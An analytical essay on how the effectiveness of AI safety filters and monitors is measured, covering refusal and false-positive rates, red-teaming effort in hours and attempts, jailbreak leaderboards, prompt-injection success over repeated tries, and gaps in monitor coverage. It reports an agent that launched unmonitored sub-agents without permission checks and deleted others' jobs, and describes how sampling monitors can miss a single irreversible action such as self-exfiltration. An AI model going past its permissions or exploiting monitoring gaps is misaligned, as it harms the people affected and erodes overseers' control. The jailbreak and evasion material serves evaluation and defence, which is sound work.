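| Recall | undefined | 95% | 50% |

As long as harm is rare, the refusal rate sets a ceiling on the false positive rate, even without labels. If every refusal was a mistake, the filter still wrongly refused only about 0.05% of harmless queries. But precision could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the refusal rate doesn't determine recall either.

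Anthropic's summary of the research describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The change of wording makes little difference to an ordinary user, given the ceiling. But it would mislead someone calculating precision, who would count all 500 refusals per million queries as false alarms and conclude that the filter caught no harmful queries.

A single rate for all traffic also doesn't show which users the filter refuses. Sharma and colleagues report that the 2025 system's extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. The filter might often refuse a chemistry student but would almost never refuse someone using Claude to plan a holiday.

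The range of topics a filter covers also affects how much traffic it refuses. The 0.38% figure comes from a version that guarded only against chemical weapons. A version built with the same method, but with rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues call that figure a false positive rate, although it too appears to be a share of all traffic.

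### An increase that became a level

Anthropic's researchers have described the 0.38% in two ways. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported it as an increase over Claude's own refusal rate. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues cited the same result as the refusal rate itself. Anthropic's summary of the newer paper calls the figure an increase, then compares it with the new 0.05% and reports an 87% drop.

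The mix-up probably makes the new system look slightly less impressive than it is. The old classifiers flagged some conversations that Claude would have refused anyway. Such conversations don't count toward an increase in refusals, but they do count toward the new system's 0.05%, which includes everything it flagged. If Claude's own refusals stayed the same, the old classifiers' flag rate was at least 0.38%, and comparing the two flag rates would show a drop of at least 87%.

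The denominators differ too, and this could matter more. The 2025 figure is a share of conversations, and the 2026 figure is a share of queries. If conversations averaged five queries and the classifiers refused only one query in each conversation with a refusal, 0.38% of conversations would be about 0.08% of queries.

In the newer paper, Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the final system with their own version of the old design. Their version refused 0.073% of production queries, and the final system's 0.05% is about 32% lower. Because their version used different underlying models and a different threshold from the system Anthropic described in 2025, the 32% isn't a correction of the 87%. It does show how much the improvement depends on which old system is used for comparison. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but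 the final system needs far less computing power than either.

Anthropic's 2025 announcement says the 0.38% increase was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic drew a separate error bar around each refusal rate, as if the two rates came from unrelated samples. But both systems presumably faced the same 5,000 conversations, so a paired test would be more suitable. If the classifiers added 19 refusals and removed none, McNemar's statistic is 19²/19, or 19, a value that chance would almost never produce.

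The increase was therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. With 19 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24% to 0.59%. The classifiers would turn away nearly two and a half times as many people at the upper end as at the lower end.

### Fewer flags for the same catch

Live traffic can show what a filter catches as well as how much it flags, as in OpenAI's evaluation of its child-abuse image classifier. The company compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, and that the images it flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the existing tool, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

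The shorter queue and the nearly doubled precision are the same improvement. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 showed abuse, and the new one flags 520, of which 100 show abuse. Precision rises from 10% to 19.2%, so a flag is 1.92 times as likely to be right. That ratio is 1/0.52 however many abusive images there are, as long as both tools flag the same number of them.

The new classifier is still a useful improvement. Reviewers would get through the queue in about half the time, or the company could lower the threshold and use the time saved to look for more abuse. Rodriguez and colleagues mention that classifiers help protect investigators from the psychological harm of seeing large amounts of traumatic material, but this benefit is smaller than it may seem. The new classifier finds as many abusive images as the old tool, so reviewers who check its flags would see just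 as many of them, and the images they no longer have to see would, on balance, be harmless.

The 48% also puts an upper limit on the old tool's precision. Precision can't exceed 100%, so if it rose by a factor of 1.92, it started at 52% or less, and at least 48% of the old tool's flags were false alarms. The result sets no lower limit, so precision could have gone from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 96%.

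The evaluation shows that the new classifier is about as good as the old one at finding abuse on this traffic, but it doesn't give either tool's recall. Both may have found 100 of 110 abusive images, or 100 of 1,000.

### Estimating what the filter missed

The main difficulty with relying on live traffic is finding the conversations that the filter misses. Reviewers can check which flags were right, so precision is fairly easy to measure. But a missed conversation looks to the operator like any other, so someone has to read conversations that the filter passed to find it.

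In the million-conversation example, the system with a 1% false positive rate leaves 989,906 conversations unflagged, five of them harmful. Suppose the operator doesn't know this and has reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random. They will almost certainly find nothing harmful, so finding nothing in the sample doesn't show that the filter catches everything.

Statisticians have a simple rule for what a clean sample supports, known as the rule of three. If the true share of harmful items is p, the chance that n random items are all harmless is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The rule asks how large p could be before a clean sample would be surprising, and takes "surprising" to mean a chance below 5%:

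(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost −p, so p is about 3/n. If a sample of n items is clean, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 3/n.

With 3,000 conversations, the limit is one in 1,000. Across all 989,906 unflagged conversations, that allows about 990 misses. The filter caught 95, so its recall could be as low as 95 out of 1,085, or 9%.

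A clean sample of this size barely distinguishes a good filter from a mediocre one. If the filter has missed five conversations, the sample is clean about 98% of the time. If it has missed 95, so that its recall is 50%, the sample is still clean about 75% of the time.

To prove a recall of 80%, the operator has to show that the filter missed no more than about 24 conversations for its 95 catches, or 24 in a million. By the rule of three, that takes a sample of about 125,000 conversations with no misses. The rule slightly overstates the number here because the sample would be an eighth of all the traffic. Reading the sample at one minute per conversation would take a full-time reviewer about a year. Even if the filter had missed only five conversations, there would be about a 50% chance of finding at least one of them in the sample, which would weaken what the operator could prove.

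YouTube can measure its violative view rate by random sampling because the rate is high enough. Among 3,000 random views, about five would break the rules. In the example, harmful conversations among the unflagged ones are more than 300 times rarer than rule-breaking views on YouTube. Random sampling works for common kinds of harm, such as insults or spam, but is close to useless for rare ones, such as attempts to build a weapon.

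### Looking where misses are likely

An operator can find missed conversations with less reviewing by having reviewers read a larger share of those that scored just below the filter's threshold. If the scores are any good, the harmful conversations the filter missed are more likely to be there than among those with much lower scores.

Suppose four of the five missed conversations are among the 9,900 unflagged ones with the highest scores, the top 1%. If reviewers read 6,000 conversations spread evenly over all the unflagged traffic, they can expect to find 0.03 misses, or one miss in every 33 such reviews. If they read 3,000 from the top 1% and 3,000 from the rest, they can expect to find 1.2 misses, 40 times as many for the same amount of reading.

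The evaluator then has to correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each miss by the number of conversations it represents. Reviewers read 30% of the top band, so each miss there counts as 3.3. They read about one in 327 of the rest, so a miss there counts as 327. Without these weights, the evaluator would greatly overestimate how common missed harm is.

Uneven sampling also gives much tighter limits for the part of the traffic where misses are likely. A clean sample of 3,000 from the top band limits the misses there to about ten, compared with 990 when a sample of the same size is drawn from all the unflagged traffic. But it sets no limit for the other 980,000 conversations. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 3,000 from those still allows about 980 misses. So the scores make it much easier to find misses and estimate their number, but hardly any easier to prove that there are few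 of them.

To avoid reading the low-scoring conversations in bulk, the operator has to assume something about them. A labelled test set can help. Suppose that 80% of the harmful test examples the filter missed had scores that would put them in the top band of live traffic. If reviewers then read the whole band and find four misses, the operator can estimate that there are five in total, after reading 9,900 conversations instead of 125,000. The estimate depends on the assumption that real missed conversations score like the ones in the test set. People who distrust test sets would therefore have to rely on one for this estimate, because live traffic alone can't provide it.

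Another method is to run two different filters on the same traffic, which requires labeling only what they flag. Ecologists count fish in a similar way. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of the next catch has marks. Suppose OpenAI's two image tools each found 100 abusive images, and 80 of these were the same. Together they found 120, so neither tool's recall can be above 83%. The new classifier found 80 of the 100 that the old one found, which suggests a recall of about 80% and a total of 125 abusive images. OpenAI must have labeled flags from both tools to compare them, so it could probably do this calculation with little extra work.

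The calculation assumes that the two tools miss images independently. Usually they don't, because some images are hard for any classifier, so the estimate of recall comes out too high. The error should be smaller for filters that work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues compared their filters' scores on jailbreak attempts and found that the scores of two text-reading filters agreed more than those of a text-reading filter and one that read Claude's internal activity. Pairing a text-reading filter with one that reads internal activity would therefore be better for estimating misses.

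None of these methods works well against people who are trying to avoid detection. In Anthropic's tests, attackers got Claude to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the filter that checks its answers did not flag them. Such an answer may have one of the lowest scores of all the traffic. A reviewer would be unlikely to draw it, and one who did might mistake it for a recipe and approve it.

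## The view that an attacker's effort is the right measure

Percentages based on test sets or random samples of traffic count each harmful request separately. Security researchers object that an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon drops the approaches that fail, looks for one that works, and then uses it for every further question.

Suppose a test set combines 20 attack techniques with 50 questions about making a weapon, for 1,000 prompts, and two filters each catch 950, a recall of 95%. The first filter misses one prompt for each question, with no pattern in which technique gets through. The second misses every prompt that uses one particular technique. An attacker who tries the techniques in random order would need about 525 attempts to get all 50 answers past the first filter and about 60 to get them past the second.

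Security researchers use the term "universal jailbreak" for an approach that works on most or all of a list of questions. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the UK AI Security Institute's attack-testing team, explains that harmful projects take many exchanges with a model, so a single bad answer matters much less than a method that keeps producing bad answers.

A high average refusal rate does not rule out a universal jailbreak. Claude and the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers together refused 95.6% of the synthetic attacks, but when Anthropic offered the public rewards for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak. Published defences that scored very well on fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

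People who hold this view prefer red-teaming, in which skilled testers attack the system. They measure how many hours the testers need to cause a serious failure, how many serious failures the testers find per thousand attempts, and whether any single approach works on the whole list of questions.

### 1,736 hours against one filter

The most detailed public example is Anthropic's January 2026 study of the successor to those classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues gave outside testers access to Claude behind four versions of the filter and asked them to find a single approach that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign, and testers earned more for each extra question they got answered.

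Language models graded the answers. For each question, they made a rubric of key details from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the undefended model's score, and an attack that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability". This count excludes an attack that gets full answers to only five questions, or one that gets answers to all eight with 40% of the detail.

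The table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

| Version of the filter | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 1 |
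| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0 |

The final version had the lowest rate, about a quarter of the old design's, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. If the old and final versions were equally easy to break, the final one would still account for at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The three newer versions taken together give stronger evidence that the new approach helped. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable about 4.5% of the time.

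For the last two versions, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward, and gave testers the earlier questions and rubrics to practise on. The practice material and higher reward should have helped testers find vulnerabilities, so the low rate is more impressive than it looks, unless the new questions were harder.

The number of attempts is an odd denominator. The testers of the final version made about 114 attempts an hour, or nearly two a minute, so many attempts were probably small variations on earlier ones. A tester who sends 100 variations of an idea instead of ten adds 90 attempts and perhaps no new chance of success, which lowers the rate without any change to the filter. For the same reason, it would be silly to turn one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts into a claim that the filter "blocks 99.9995% of attacks". (Converting a rate per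 attempt into a rate per attacker is a separate problem.)

Hours are easier to interpret, but they can cover either the successful tester or the whole campaign. The tester who found the one vulnerability in the final version reported spending 30 hours on it. The whole campaign took an estimated 1,736 hours, including the work of everyone who found nothing. An attacker who reads only the first figure would be too optimistic, because it comes from the one person who succeeded. The campaign estimate comes from access logs, so it may leave out time testers spent planning away from the system.

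The two kinds of measure can also give conflicting results. The second and third versions had almost identical rates per thousand attempts, yet testers broke the third faster, in 33 hours on average. That could be due to the filter, or to the testers, who were better prepared and better paid.

### What "no universal jailbreak" covers

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, no tester has yet discovered a universal jailbreak for the final version. The paper makes the narrower claim that no attack drew answers to all eight questions at half the undefended model's level of detail. A footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight, so it seems to qualify.

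Even on the stricter definition, a test with no failures only sets an upper limit on how often failures occur. By the rule of three, 1,736 hours with no universal jailbreak is compatible with a true rate of about one per 580 hours. Five people working full time would put in 580 hours in about three weeks.

This limit holds only for testers like the ones in the programme. Those testers had also found no attack that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions. But according to another footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak therefore didn't show that none existed, and nothing in the study rules out the same outcome for the final version.

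But an attack can succeed and still give the attacker poor answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two ways of disguising requests and answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. This variation worries them because attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Ten minutes, seven hours, six hours

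The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has the best-known figures on testers' time because it has tested many companies' safeguards. Its testers have found universal jailbreaks for every system they have tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first system's safeguards on biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Getting past the second system's safeguards took over seven hours and a new attack.

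UKTN (2025) described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. It is probably a real improvement, particularly since the second system required a new attack, but the figure of 40 comes from only one observation of each system. If a tester were equally likely to succeed in any minute of work, the times needed to break two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from about 1 to more than 1,600.

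More recent figures are for hacking rather than biology. In spring 2026, the institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it worked on every malicious request in the test, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had supplied those requests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. For the next model, GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours, according to OpenAI's account as relayed by Penligent, a security vendor. These attacks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI blocked the ones it knew about before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

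The time an attack takes depends on the topic and the testers' tools as well as the safeguards, so seven hours followed by six does not show a slight decline. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, a 30-fold difference due to topic. Six hours for hacking may therefore be a large improvement. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes the testers using a custom algorithm to send a system thousands of automated prompts after it had refused a request. If their tools improve every year, a constant six hours would mean that the safeguards are improving too.

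Machine time is even harder to interpret. OpenAI reports spending over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. This figure measures how hard the company looked. It can't be compared with six hours of a person's time, and it doesn't indicate how hard the model is to break without the number and severity of the jailbreaks found.

### The same attacks on four models

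According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. Running the same attacks on every model is one way to answer the complaint that results depend on the testers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this at the nonprofit FAR.AI in July 2026 for *AI Security Leaderboard*. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from 67 known techniques, and an experienced tester put together another 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

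| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is far too large to be luck. Skill also made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%.

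The dollar figures depend on how they are calculated and on the developer's prices. For hacking with Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $24, which is the total spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what it would cost an attacker to find just one and confirm that it is reliable, which is $206 if the attacker first screens each candidate on eight requests and $954 without screening. The ranking of the models stays the same, but all three figures are proportional to what the developer charges for using the model, so a developer that doubled its prices would appear twice as secure.

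The $14,000 figure is a lower bound, again calculated with the rule of three, and it depends on how much FAR.AI tested. If FAR.AI had run twice as many attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled for the same two models.

Grading errors can also hide universal jailbreaks. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated grader against human labels, it had missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. In their cost estimates, biology is the only area with no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The grader may be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason, because ten attacks reached the 75% threshold in biology on the earlier Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that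 they may have undercounted jailbreaks but argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between models.

Using the same attacks on every model means the attacks can't adapt. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that adjust an attack to the model's responses, so their test is in effect a shared test set made of attacks. That probably helps explain why GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 when the UK institute's testers had broken pre-launch versions of GPT-5.6 in every round, although OpenAI's fixes in between must have helped too. A developer who wants to know whether its model is behind its rivals can use the FAR.AI result. The institute's result is a better estimate of what a skilled and persistent attacker could do, even though it is harder to compare with other results.

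A shared set of attacks can still add information to an average score. On OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests, compared with 91.5% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The 59% presumably counts the model's own refusals and not requests blocked by the separate filters around it. Someone who saw only that figure would expect Sol to do badly in FAR.AI's test.

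### False alarms and ordinary users

A filter that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak, so attacker effort, like recall, should be reported with a false positive rate, or at least a refusal rate. Security researchers can easily accept this, and Cunningham and colleagues reported refusal rates alongside vulnerabilities.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that most people who get harmful answers from a chatbot aren't trying to get past its safeguards. Careless or distressed users may account for much of the everyday harm. A filter that takes an expert hours to get past will often stop someone who asks outright, but the UK AI Security Institute found that coverage can be uneven even within one category of misuse, and that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. A filter built for weapons also doesn't block self-harm content.

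The better reply is to measure effort only for harms that take a determined attacker and to use other measures for the rest. OpenAI does something close to this. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its tests on disallowed content and mental health at the lowest reasoning settings, because those account for the vast majority of use, and added tests for users under 18. For GPT-6 Astra, it combined red-teaming with difficult requests taken from live traffic and checked for unnecessary refusals. A teenager who writes about self-harm may send only one message, so the useful measure there is the share of such messages that the system handles properly, rather than the hours an expert would need to break it.

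## What the percentage is a percentage of

People who trust shared test sets divide by the number of labelled examples, those who trust live traffic divide by whatever users sent, and security researchers divide by attempts or hours. Published percentages often come without their denominator, so readers compare figures that measure different things.

The launch of OpenAI's image classifier produced three such figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the tool on 16 November 2026, and Newsroom America relayed results from three companies that had tried it early: fal, which runs image and video models for developers; invideo AI, which makes a video generator; and SafetyKit, which sells content moderation.

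| Partner | Figure | What it is a share of | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| fal | 72% | High-confidence flags (the share that reviewers confirmed as new abuse images) | Precision |
| invideo AI | One in four | Flagged cases (the share that led to a ban) | Enforcement rate |
| SafetyKit | 90% | Drawings and animations that sexualize children (the share detected) | Recall |

One classifier on one service could produce all three numbers, so they don't show that the classifier works well for SafetyKit and badly for invideo AI. Suppose users upload 2,000 abusive images, and the classifier flags 2,500 images, of which 1,800 are abusive. Precision is 72% (1,800 of 2,500) and recall is 90% (1,800 of 2,000). If the 1,800 images came from 625 accounts and the service bans all 625, there is one ban for every four flags.

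The ban rate is the least informative measure of the classifier, because it depends on the company's rules. In ChatGPT, OpenAI responds to an attempt to find abusive material by showing a warning, deleting the conversation and pausing the user's access for 24 hours. It closes accounts only after repeated violations, so a company with this policy could have a perfect classifier and a ban rate near zero.

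The 72% counts only new images. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that companies pair classifiers like this one with hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of abuse images that investigators have already verified. If fal's hash matching had removed the known images first, the other 28% of flags were mostly mistakes or cases that reviewers couldn't settle. If it hadn't, some of the 28% were known abuse images, and the classifier was right more than 72% of the time.

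### Messages, conversations and users

Two recall figures can also have different denominators, because evaluators count different units. They may count single messages, whole conversations, agent sessions (each can contain hundreds of actions), attack attempts, or users.

Suppose 100 people each have one conversation with a chatbot and make 20 harmful requests in it. A filter catches 1,900 of the 2,000 requests, or 95%, and its misses are random. It catches at least one request in all 100 conversations, but it catches every request in only about 36 of them, because 0.95 to the 20th power is about 0.36. The filter's maker could truthfully advertise 95%, 100% or 36%, depending on which of these it counts.

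The 100% is a reasonable figure for a monitor whose flags go to a human reviewer, because one flag is enough to make the reviewer open the conversation. But the 36% matters more for a filter that is supposed to keep a dangerous recipe from getting out, at least if a single answer is enough to cause harm.

Counting by message also gives the most weight to the people who send the most. If one spammer sends 901 of a service's 1,000 harmful messages and 99 other people send one each, a filter that catches all of the spammer's messages and no others has a recall of 90% by message and 1% by user.

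Base rates also depend on the unit. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages and 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Combining the user figure with a false positive rate per message would overestimate precision several times over.

False alarms add up in the same way as misses. At a false positive rate of 0.05% per query, someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries a year would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful refusal if every query carried the same risk. In practice the risk is concentrated on people such as chemistry students, so the share of users affected is probably well below 39%.

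### From one attempt to twenty

An attacker's chances also build up over repeated attempts. In Anthropic's test of its 2025 classifiers, 4.4% of synthetic attacks succeeded. If an attacker makes n attempts, each with the same chance p of success and each independent of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 4.4% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. So a system that "blocks over 95% of attacks" could still fail against most attackers who make 20 attempts.

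The 59% is not a forecast, because the attempts usually aren't independent. A filter that has blocked a request once will probably block a slight rewording of it. Success rates also vary widely between attackers and between topics. Suppose 10% of attackers succeed on 44% of their attempts and the other 90% never succeed. The average success rate per attempt is still 4.4%, but after 20 attempts only about 10% of attackers have succeeded at least once. The formula gives too high a figure whenever success rates differ between attackers and each attacker's rate stays the same across attempts.

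When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results on prompt injection that show the size of this effect. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The middle column shows what the formula predicts from the success rate for a single attempt.

| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4.7% |
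| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

At ten attempts, the formula's estimate is only slightly too high. At 100, it predicts that almost every attack will succeed, but only 63% did. That is still 13 times the rate for one attempt, so a company that publishes only the single-attempt rate greatly understates how often a persistent attacker could succeed.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Suppose that for each question exactly one of 20 known techniques gets past the filter. A technique picked at random works 5% of the time, so the formula gives a 64% chance of success in 20 attempts. But an attacker who tries each technique once is certain to succeed. Attackers who learn from refusals do something similar, because they stop repeating what has failed.

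The operator can limit the number of attempts by closing an account after three blocks. An attacker with a 4.4% chance of success per attempt then has about a 13% chance of succeeding before losing the account, compared with 59% over 20 attempts. How much this helps depends on how easily the attacker can open another account. The same filter can therefore protect two products to very different degrees, depending on what each company does after a block.

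### What the proactive rate leaves out

On social platforms, the proactive rate is the share of removed content that the platform found before any user reported it. It is not a detection rate, because its denominator is only the content the platform removed, so anything the platform never found is missing from both parts of the fraction.

In October 2021, Guy Rosen, a vice-president at Facebook (now Meta), wrote that the company's systems had detected over 97% of the hate speech it removed, up from 23.6% when it began reporting the measure. The Wall Street Journal had just published a very different figure from internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. In March 2021, a team at the company had estimated that its automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech on the platform. The team's estimate for violence and incitement was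 0.6%.

Both figures can be true. Take 1,000 hateful posts that all get the same number of views. The platform's systems find and remove 39 of them, and a user's report leads to the removal of one more. The proactive rate is 39 out of 40, or 97.5%, but the platform has removed only 4% of the hate speech.

If the platform then stopped reading users' reports, it would remove 39 posts instead of 40, and its proactive rate would rise to 100%. This is a serious flaw in a measure of performance. The rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the technology. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would act on less severe violations only after someone reported them, which by itself should lower the proactive rate for those categories.

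Facebook replied that removal is the wrong focus. Rosen argued that the prevalence of hate speech matters more. Prevalence had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about five views in every 10,000. The company also said that the leaked percentages left out its other methods, such as showing a doubtful post to fewer people, and that it set a high bar for automatic removal to avoid mistakes.

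This is a good defence of the platform but not of the 97%. If the team's estimate was roughly right, automatic removal can't explain much of the fall in prevalence, because removing 4% of something reduces it by only 4%. Most of the fall must then have come from the other methods or from changes in what people posted. A reader who took the 97% for a detection rate would have wrongly credited automatic removal.

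A plain count of catches has the same gap, because it doesn't show how many problems were missed. Before training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked its training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on, for flaws that would reward bad behaviour. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the check had found numerous problems, which its staff fixed. It added that it had not quantified how effective the check was and that some flawed environments had got through. Reporting a count with those limits is more honest than presenting it as a percentage of the problems found.

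### More than what?

Vendors often advertise how much more harmful content a product blocks than an alternative does, instead of the share it blocks. In April 2024, Amazon released Guardrails for Bedrock, a set of filters for developers who use its AI platform, and advertised that they could block up to 85% more harmful content than the protection built into some of the models on the platform.

If a model refuses 10 out of 100 harmful requests by itself, a claim that added filters block "85% more" could mean three things. Read literally, 85% more than 10 is 18.5, which would leave over 80 requests unblocked. If the filters instead stop 85% of the 90 requests that the model lets through, the total is 86.5. If "85% more" means 85 percentage points, the total is 95. A customer can't choose between these readings without knowing how many requests the model refuses by itself.

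The size of a relative claim also depends on the baseline. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the classifiers raised the number of attacks refused from 14 to 95.6 out of 100, so the company could have advertised that the system blocked 583% more attacks. If the model had already refused 80, the same total would have been only 20% more. A vendor gets the largest percentage by using the weakest model as the baseline, and the words "as much as" and "some" in Amazon's claim allow it to do so.

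In March 2025 Amazon announced that its image filters could block up to 88% of harmful multimodal content, meaning content that includes images as well as text. This figure can't be compared directly with the 85% from the year before, because the 88% is a share of harmful content, while the 85% is an increase over an unstated baseline.

OpenAI claims that its image classifier flags 48% fewer images than its existing tool. The 48% is a percentage of the images the existing tool flagged, so the claim is most useful to OpenAI's own reviewers, who know how many that was.

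Claims about raw numbers of blocked attacks are also hard to interpret, because a vendor that blocked 40% more attacks this quarter than last may have a better filter, more customers or more attackers.

### Traffic the monitor doesn't read

A recall figure also covers only the traffic that a monitor reads. If harmful conduct is equally common in the traffic it reads and the traffic it doesn't, the monitor's overall recall is the share of traffic it reads multiplied by its recall on that traffic.

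The monitor that Anthropic described in April 2026 flagged 87% of the standard transcripts on its hardest test. If a monitor with that recall reads a random 25% of an agent's actions, it has a 0.25 × 0.87, or about 22%, chance of catching a single dangerous action. If the agent repeats the action ten times, and both the sampling and the misses are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.7825¹⁰, or about 91%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to save money when the concern is repeated behavior, but a poor way to catch a single action that does irreversible damage, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server.

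The 91% also depends on how the operator draws the sample. If the operator picks a quarter of the users or sessions and reads everything in them, then ten dangerous actions in one session are either all in the sample or all outside it. The chance of catching at least one is then 25%, barely higher than for a single action. An operator who samples this way and one who samples each action independently could both truthfully report 25% coverage and 87% recall.

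When harm isn't evenly spread across traffic, coverage can overstate or understate how much of it a filter sees. Suppose a filter with a recall of 95% reads 99% of traffic, but a fifth of the harmful requests are in the other 1%. The filter then catches 76% of the harmful requests. An attacker who learns which 1% goes unread can send everything there, and the filter will catch none of it. Even OpenAI's 99.9% coverage of its internal coding agents, if it applies to sessions, would leave tens of thousands unread out of tens of millions.

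Tests can have gaps in coverage too. Three days after publishing its April report, Anthropic corrected a passage about its testers' attacks on the monitoring of its training process. The testers had attacked one key component, not the full system.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) describes several larger gaps. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes the company conceding that its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover all employees, or all use of the computing clusters that hold very sensitive resources. In one incident, an employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on such a cluster. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring. Staff found out because the agents deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Even a monitor that caught every harmful output it read would have missed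 this, because it wouldn't have read these agents' outputs.

### The 133 million exchanges

The largest gap involved the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic began deploying models with these classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers were inactive on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

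A setting meant for internal use caused this by switching off both blocking and logging, so no flagged traffic reached a reviewer. The only way to find that traffic later was to go back to the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Anthropic adds in a footnote that before April 2026 someone who wanted a weapon could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

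After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people on these platforms had typed during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | – |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
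| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a few conversations could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

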